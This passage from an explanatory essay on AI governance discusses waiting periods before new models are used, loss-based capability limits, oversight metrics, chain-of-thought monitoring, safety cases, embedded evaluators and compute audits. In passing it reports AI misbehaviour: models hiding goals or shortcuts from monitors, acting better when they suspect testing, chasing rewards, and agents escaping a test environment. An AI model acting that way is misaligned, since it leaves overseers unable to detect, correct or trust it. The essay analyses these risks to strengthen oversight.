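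The AI Futures Project, the research group that publishes Lifland's essays, models how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Lifland used its model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

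| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, the company carries on with its best permitted model, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let *W* be the length of the wait, *v_old* the speed of research with the old model and *v_new* the speed with the new one. The work done during the wait would have taken *W* × *v_old* ÷ *v_new* with the new model, so the time lost is:

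delay = W × (1 − v_old ÷ v_new)

If the new model makes research twice as fast, a 14-day wait sets the company back 7 days. If it makes research only 10 percent faster, the wait sets the company back little more than one day. These delays add up over successive models, so the total delay to a distant milestone can exceed 14 days. If AI research sped up until new models arrived every few days, a 14-day wait would keep researchers several models behind. This effect is why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

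Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland calls these assumptions generous, since a law might pass later or cover only large jumps in capability. The 14-day estimate assumes that the company keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. All of Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland describes the uncertainty for the longer wait as high. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm these figures, because both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling.

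The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up research, which METR could judge only roughly at Anthropic. If new models help researchers less than the AI Futures Project assumes, a wait would delay AI progress less, but progress would also be slower without one.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers but hardly change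 when dangerous AI arrives.

The postponement may have done more for safety work than for the pace of AI. The Straits Times reports that it helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work in recent months, mostly from teams that build models, and that more than 100 others were following. Because these moves add people who can check the models and leave fewer to make them more capable, they could affect the oversight gap more than the six-week delay does.

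### What could overseers do in 14, 60 or 90 days?

The value of a wait also depends on how long overseers' work takes. Some past investigations and tests give an idea:

| Task | Time it took | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model | Up to 3 days | In 14 days |
| METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 | About 3 weeks | In 60 days |
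| Understanding the suspicious traffic from OpenAI's agents | About 2 months | Barely in 60 days |
| Preparing Fable 5's safeguards | Under 3 months | In 90 days |

The hidden-goal test shows that overseers' access to a model can matter as much as the time they have to study it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden goal, but the fourth failed when it could only talk to the model as a customer would, without seeing its training data or internal workings.

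That model had one planted flaw, and the teams knew they were looking for something. Unknown problems can take much longer to find. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that discovery, and a 60-day wait at about the same time. Even a 90-day wait would have left only a month to respond.

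More staff can shorten some of this work. By the earlier calculation, testing an AI overseer would require about 3,000 planted faults, each taking an hour to prepare. With eight-hour working days, 38 people could prepare them in 14 days, 9 people in 60 days or 6 people in 90. But extra staff can't make a delayed effect appear sooner, so a trial that trained reviewers for a month and tested them again three months later would take four months however many people ran it.

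Overseers could start work before the waiting period begins. Evaluators inside the company can test unfinished versions of a model during training and prepare their tests in advance, then use the 14 days to check whether the finished model behaves differently. They could also use the new model to help, as Anthropic's security staff may do. This is most useful for finding faults that a person or program can easily confirm.

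The waits would add little to overseers' general capacity. If capacity grows 80 percent a year through added staff and skill, as assumed earlier, it would rise by about 2 percent in two weeks and 10 percent in two months. Existing overseers can use a waiting period to finish particular checks, but it is too short to produce many new overseers.

### Is a short wait worth having?

Häggström argues that a 14-day wait is absurdly short. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and no progress happens during the waits, the company gains 84 days (6 × 14). Häggström considers both assumptions optimistic. If each generation instead doubled the speed of research and work continued during the waits, the simplified formula above would give only 42 days.

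The proposed legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days by Häggström's method, roughly the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, because they count the research that continues during the wait. They conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not gain a year or two.

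Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and should preferably abandon the project.

Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees value in practising a short one. Anthropic would have to decide which models count, separate safety research from capability research, and keep a new model out of the coding tools its researchers use every day. Mistakes would do less harm during a voluntary 14-day trial than under a law that covered the whole industry. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the company was keeping its promise. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a delay to internal use requires verified reports of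 what the company's computers are doing.

Practice would be much more useful if Anthropic published what happened. It could report how often researchers used a new model too early, whether the wait slowed their work, and which checks the evaluators had not finished by day 14. If important checks were regularly unfinished by then, the company would have a specific reason to wait longer, and legislators would have better evidence for choosing between 60 days, 90 days and something longer.

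## How would anyone know that overseers have caught up?

A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not overseers are ready, while a conditional rule ends the wait only when overseers meet a standard. A conditional rule therefore requires someone to measure both how capable the AI is and how well people can oversee it. OpenAI and Anthropic published new figures on capability in November and December 2026, though they disagree about which measure a limit should use. Oversight is harder to measure, because although researchers have worked out what companies could count, developers haven't agreed on a score that would show overseers are ready. One of the main tools for monitoring AI models also seems to be getting less reliable as the models improve.

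### Measuring capability by prediction

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts new text after the first stage, so lower is better.

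Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the beginning of the sentence and looks up the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. Suppose two models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 20% |
| like | 20% | 40% |
| chocolate | 5% | 10% |

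The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities:

Model A: (2.30 + 1.61 + 3.00) ÷ 3 = 2.30

Model B: (1.61 + 0.92 + 2.30) ÷ 3 = 1.61

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which gives 10 for Model A and 5 for Model B. Model A is as unsure as someone guessing among ten equally likely words. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

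OpenAI published this figure for its models on 22 November, using code from its own codebase as the test text. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model the company hasn't released. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 47 and then 48. Stanciuc notes that new skills came with these seemingly small steps, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. When OpenAI published the figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which skill would appear at which loss.

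In the essay that accompanied the data, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that AI developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Loss is also a practical measure. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and unlike on ordinary benchmarks, models don't reach a maximum score. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give them early warning of a powerful model.

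### OpenAI's "common limits"

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's passage, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full, gives only one example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

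This proposal comes closer to the conditional rule than the other proposals of 2026, because its condition concerns oversight and has no end date. But a company could build a better monitor without enough people who know how to use it. A milestone that tested overseers would require them to catch a stated share of faults with the new monitor.

Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, but expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

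How soon models reach that range depends on which trend continues. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model was 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's range in November, so the remaining time is:

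at the recent rate: 0.032 ÷ 0.156 = 0.2 years

at the earlier rate: 0.032 ÷ 0.022 = 1.5 years

OpenAI would therefore reach the range in early 2027 at the recent rate, or in the first half of 2028 at the earlier rate. If developers want to agree on a limit above that range, they may have only a couple of months.

The recent rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If so, part of the steep fall is delayed progress arriving together. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could result from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only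 a small amount of test text.

Other measures of capability haven't sped up nearly as much as the loss has. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers offered in December to explain this. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with a much lower loss may gain less than expected from working on a problem at length.

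### Why two companies' losses don't compare

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's lower figures therefore don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's, whose loss is 0.761.

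One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose the next word is "unhappiness". One company's model treats it as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 8. Another company's model splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness" and gives each piece a probability of 1 in 2. The chance of the whole word is the same, because ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. But the loss per token is very different:

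one token: ln 8 = 2.08

three tokens: (ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 2) ÷ 3 = 0.69

If the industry agreed that nobody may go below a loss of 1.0 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, even though their models predict equally well. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, so without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit.

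People at OpenAI replied that this is easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens gives both models in the example a loss of 0.19 per letter. The companies would still have to use the same test text. If they published it, future models might train on it, so an outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

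Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released the company's loss curve in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes these drawbacks in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

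| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

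Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. Under a limit, they would want their loss to look worse than it is, and they could easily do this by, for instance, changing how training winds down or using a test text whose format doesn't suit the model. The final product could be just as good, since customers never see the loss. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

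Critics of OpenAI's proposal disagree about how easily developers could game a measure based on a model's loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could surely raise the loss while hardly harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is easy to do by sabotaging the model's result on a known text, but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

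Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it harder on tasks with automatic rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of such tasks, and if one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to chase scores. The company's automated audits gave four recent models these scores for misbehaviour, where lower is better:

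| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is weak evidence for letting pretraining run ahead, as Kaplan partly concedes. The comparison includes only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it suspected someone was watching.

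Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and also track models' capability after all their training, their ability to escape monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. Embedded evaluators would also test the company's internal models, which can be stronger than the ones customers can use. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers, scored 179.4.

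Regulators could combine the two companies' measures by applying a limit as soon as either the loss or the capability score reached its threshold. They could then catch a strong pretrained model before reinforcement learning began, as well as a model like o3 whose abilities came mostly from that later stage. Developers would also have less to gain from gaming just one measure.

### What a company could count

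A capability measure can tell a developer when to stop, but the developer also needs a measure of oversight to know when to start again. Lorica argues that whether people are getting better at monitoring AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. The most detailed list of candidates comes from Chan and colleagues, whose definition of the oversight gap runs through this whole subject. Four of their measures bear most directly on whether overseers are keeping up:

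| Measure | How a company would collect it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Survey staff when they approve a training run or a release | Demand for oversight, and how much people exercised |
| Researchers' time | Software that classifies what is on their screens | How much oversight people carry out |
| Missed errors | Later checks on a random sample of AI-made work | The oversight gap itself |
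| Sabotage tests | Tell an AI to sabotage a sealed-off copy of the research process | Capacity to catch sabotage |

The survey would ask, for example, whether an AI had suggested the options, whether staff had adopted its recommendation without much change, and how they had overseen it. If AI's part in launching training runs grew each quarter, its mistakes could do more damage and people would need to check it more carefully. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

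Time records would show whether researchers were using the hours AI saves them to carry out reviews, but hours are a poor guide to the quality of those reviews. A tired engineer who scrolls through code for an hour adds as much to the total as one who spends the hour finding a fault.

Checks for missed errors are the most informative of the four and, among the oversight measures that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies, take the most effort. The company picks AI-written code changes or analyses at random and examines them again. It records whether a person had reviewed each one, what was wrong, how serious it was and when somebody found out. Suppose it does this for 1,000 code changes a year:

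| | Faults in the AI's work | Caught in the first review | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Second year | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |

Fewer faults got through in the second year, but only because the AI made fewer; the reviewers had become worse at finding them. A company that tracked only the number of missed faults would think its overseers were improving, and might let many more through if the next model made more mistakes or hid them. A standard for overseers therefore needs to measure the share of faults caught as well as the number missed.

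The second check can miss faults too. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution works for reviewers. If one reviewer finds 40 faults and another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same, the estimated total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different faults, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same faults, as AI reviewers do, the true number is higher. A company that used two AI models for this check would probably underestimate how many faults remain.

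Some of this measurement has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans for evaluators from several organisations, embedded in the company, to monitor such figures. Publishing them is useful even without a threshold, because a trend over several quarters would show whether oversight was keeping pace with automation.

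### Tests with planted errors

A company that plants errors knows the answers in advance, so it can score its oversight within days instead of waiting for faults in real work to come to light. In the sabotage tests of Chan and colleagues, an AI is told to insert a backdoor or manipulate a result, and the company counts how often its normal oversight catches the sabotage. These tests don't show whether the AI would do this unprompted, and the sealed-off copy of the research process may differ from the real one.

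The size of the test matters a great deal. Suppose overseers have to find nine in ten planted faults, and a team that really finds only eight in ten takes a test with 20 faults. It needs to find at least 18, and has a 21 percent chance of doing so by luck. If the company may repeat the test with new faults until the team passes, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.79⁵ = 69%

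With 200 faults, the same team would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. A regulator would therefore have to set the number of faults and attempts as well as the pass mark, and require companies to report failed attempts.

A fixed pass mark would also allow more serious faults through as the amount of AI work grew. If agents produce 1,000 serious faults a year and overseers catch 99 percent, ten get through. If agents do ten times as much work at the same fault rate, overseers who still catch 99 percent miss 100. To keep the number at ten, the pass mark would have to rise to 99.9 percent.

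Testing overseers on a model that doesn't exist yet is harder, because its faults could be different in kind from those of existing models. If the rule forbids a company from training the next model, nobody can collect examples of its faults. A rule could instead let the company train the model but require it to stay in a sealed test environment until overseers pass a test on its work. That gives much better evidence, but it means creating the model before anyone knows whether they can oversee it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, so the overseers would first have to be confident that the environment was secure.

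### When the monitor stops working

Pachocki's example of a milestone depends on how overseers use models' written reasoning today. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Overseers, usually with the help of another AI, read it for signs of cheating or deception. An agent might write that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and a monitor can flag this before the agent does it.

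The method works only while models write down what they are really doing, and a developer could accidentally train them not to. Suppose a company penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning. The model could then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of avoiding them. If it used to mention 90 of every 100 shortcuts it took and now mentions 30, the monitor raises a third as many alarms even though the model takes as many shortcuts as before.

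Anyone who judged progress by the monitor's alarms would see a great improvement, and a rule that based its milestone on the number of alarms might let the company go ahead just as its monitor became less reliable. Overseers therefore need to compare the model's reasoning with a separate record of what it did, such as the files it changed.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers avoid that mistake. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. These findings are the best argument for OpenAI's focus on loss, because they suggest that better pretraining itself makes monitoring less effective. Kaplan accepts the risk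 but replies that the AI models used as monitors also improve with pretraining.

A successor to monitors that read what a model writes might read the model's internal calculations directly. The new monitor would need to pass a test that the old one fails to count as a milestone. Researchers could train models to hide a goal or take unmentioned shortcuts, as earlier auditing experiments did, and see how many the new monitor exposes. They would have to repeat the test on each new model, since a monitor that works on one model may fail on the next.

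### Safety cases as a gate

A single score can't cover everything that might go wrong, so some proposals would have developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer would have to persuade reviewers before it trained or used a more capable model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases by the time they first use models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range.

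A company that wants to let a new agent work on its code might rest its case for doing so on four claims: monitors watch every place the agent runs, they would notice sabotage, they are trustworthy, and people would respond to an alarm in time. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that embedded evaluators test claims much like the first three. They note that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, have become the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies.

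Breaking the case into claims lets reviewers look for the weakest one and see how quickly doubts add up. If reviewers are 90 percent confident in each of the four claims and the claims are independent, they should be only 66 percent confident in the whole case (0.9⁴).

A safety case also tacitly assumes that its reviewers are competent. A developer, perhaps with an AI's help, could write a fluent 300-page case that contains a flaw, and reviewers who missed the flaw would approve it. To test whether they can catch such flaws, reviewers could take their own planted-error test, in which they review several old safety cases, some with a serious flaw deliberately added.

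Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could run such a gate well at present, because assessors may not be able to judge risk competently. Stein-Perlman goes further in the comments on Davidmanheim's post, arguing that even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of this or is likely to find out soon. If so, a gate that required strong evidence would stay closed, and a more lenient one would let through whoever wrote the most persuasive document.

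Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or delay their use of new models for that research. Regulators could apply either measure without first judging whether a model was safe, which is a good reason to start with these simpler limits. But someone would still have to decide when to relax them, and would need the same evidence about models and overseers to do so. People would have to develop that evidence while the limits were in place.

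### Who sets the standard and who reads the results?

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. Pachocki asks for an industry standard, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, links the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. If companies write the standard together, no company can set its own easy test, but all of them would benefit from a low pass mark. Outside evaluators or a government agency would have less reason to be lenient, but they would need enough information to judge.

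Access to evidence has been a problem even when a developer cooperates with its reviewer. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's public assessment of its research, saying the information could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it, so readers at least knew when they had to take METR's word.

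The results of oversight tests may be easier to publish. A company could report that its reviewers caught 83 percent of 200 planted faults without revealing how it trains its models. Chan and colleagues do expect companies to treat some measures of oversight as sensitive, because poor results would raise safety concerns. But the public most needs to know about poor results, and a regulator could require companies to share their results at least with an evaluator who certifies whether each company passed.

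Evaluators also need to keep the timing of the test secret from the people taking it. If a company's engineers know which week the planted faults will arrive, they will read more carefully that week. An evaluator could mix the faults into ordinary work throughout the year and remove them before they reached a product. The company's leaders would have to approve this without telling the engineers when to expect the faults.

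### What if overseers never pass?

A conditional rule has no built-in end. If the successor to today's monitors turned out to be impossible, developers who kept their promise would stay below the first limit permanently. That would be correct if going further were unsafe, but a serious mistake if overseers were ready and the test was too crude to show it.

During a long wait, companies could also keep improving their methods without training a model that crossed the limit. If research continued at 2026's rate, one year of these improvements would be enough to lower loss by 0.156, more than the 0.143 difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that was then free to use them all could make several years' worth of earlier progress in one step, and overseers who had passed a test for the next level might face a model far beyond it. Successive limits, as Pachocki suggests, would prevent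 this among companies that obey them, because passing each test would raise the limit by only one level. They would not help if someone stole the unused methods, which is one of Stein-Perlman's objections.

A fixed date for reviewing the test would be a better safeguard than an expiry date for the rule, because a company could wait for the rule to expire instead of training its overseers. If overseers' scores rose from 60 to 75 to 82 percent over three quarters, against a pass mark of 90, the wait would be working and everyone could estimate how much longer it might take. If the scores stayed at 60 percent for a year, the reviewers would have to find out whether the training, the tools or the test was at fault. Meanwhile, the rule could allow uses of AI that need little human judgement, such as producing proofs that a computer can check.

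## How could one country enforce the pace?

A test of overseers can slow AI progress only if someone can stop a company whose overseers fail the test. Most frontier developers are American, and Congress has not given anyone that power over the models they train or use internally. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, but they can only report what they find. The most detailed enforcement plan would have auditors track what companies do with their computing power. Companies could start this tracking before there is a law, but they would have reasons to cheat, and few people are qualified to catch them.

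### What an enforcer has to check

Anyone can see when a company releases a model. To enforce a pace, an inspector also has to know which models the company is training, which ones its staff and agents use, and how it uses its computing power.

Suppose a law bars a company from using a new model for AI research for 60 days. An inspector would have to establish that none of the company's computers is running the model for that purpose. Lifland points out that the company could also do the research through a model on sale to customers, its own or a competitor's, and bring the results in-house.

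Safety requirements need similar checks. A company could evade a rule that a monitor must watch every agent by running unmonitored agents on computers the auditors don't know about. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every pacing rule requires auditors to confirm that the computers they can see are doing what the company reports, and that there are no others. To look for hidden computers, auditors could compare the company's reports with its chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills.

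### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment. Evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them.

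Anthropic acted on this within about a month. A METR team began receiving employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still make them remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Altman has promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

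Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let METR examine their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A disagreement in November shows how little an evaluator can do with its findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is about as long as METR's time horizon now takes to double. METR didn't cause the whole delay, since Anthropic's report only came out in August. But even if METR had reached its view in July, it could only have published it.

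### Can evaluators who only report enforce a pace?

A report can't make a company slow down unless someone else acts on it. If evaluators reported that a company had broken its promised waiting period, customers might leave, staff might object and legislators might step in.

Rosenbacke and colleagues name three things that bank supervisors have and embedded evaluators lack. Supervisors' funding comes from the state or a levy, so a bank can't cut it off after an unwelcome finding. They have a known series of steps for escalating a concern, from a question to a warning to an order. They also have the power to intervene, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

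Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with close personal ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but friendships are hard to avoid in such a small field.

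Even a supervisor with strong powers can fail to use them. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to turn evaluators into supervisors. A fund shared by all the laboratories would pay them. They would take a concern to a senior person in the company, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop three kinds of action:

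- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a test environment.

Companies could agree to this by contract before any law required it. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But an AI company could refuse to sign or renew the contract, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a law would eventually have to replace the contract.

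Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each laboratory to announce in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. They call unfinished checks that carry over to the next generation of models "review debt". At first a laboratory would only publish its rule, and later the contract would make it binding. The rule would tie the pace of AI to the progress of its reviewers, but it would not test how good the reviewers are. They accept that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

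The industry's existing agreement is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump described it as "morally binding", so a company that broke it would probably face criticism but no penalty. The accord may bring evaluators into more companies, but it relies on those companies to police themselves.

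### Following the computing power

Larsen and Dean's plan for verified compute allocation disclosures would give enforcers something to count. On the Larsen and Dean website for the proposal, it has four steps:

1. *Logging.* The company records every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model, code or data it used. If an agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
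2. *Classification.* The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems then sort the jobs by purpose. A job counts as capabilities research if it helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.
3. *Publication.* Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of computing power that went to each purpose, with its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
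4. *Outside audit.* An independent auditor verifies the figures, and the published report lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
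| Filters that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A government could then limit the share for capabilities research. The company could still earn money from its chips by serving more customers, so a cap would cost it less than a pause that left the chips idle.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. They aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, and they want governments to spend the year preparing something more durable.

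A year may seem a small return for such a deep cut. But researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, so progress would slow by less than the cut in computing power. Assume, for illustration, that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power available. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent would then slow research by this factor:

√(66 ÷ 15) = 2.1

Work that would have taken 11 months would take about 23, a delay of one year.

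In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested setting minimum shares of computing power instead. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide which projects were about safety, because a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would be giving it away to competitors.

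### How could a company misreport?

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version would work against a company determined to cheat. A company might label capabilities research as safety work, or move it to computers outside the audit. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor can't check what those jobs did. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Even if nobody lied, the figures could become inaccurate because teams could choose the more convenient label for borderline projects.

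Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, one that reported using 15 percent might actually be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than its limit. Under the square-root assumption, its research would run 18 percent faster than it would at the cap. A cap could still work with an error of that size, but a ban on training above a certain level might not, since 6 percent of a large company's chips could be enough to train a powerful model in secret.

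The published sample would help to catch false labels. If a share *f* of the computing power labelled as other work is really capabilities research, and the sample reflects how much computing power each project uses, the chance that 30 projects include at least one false label is:

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

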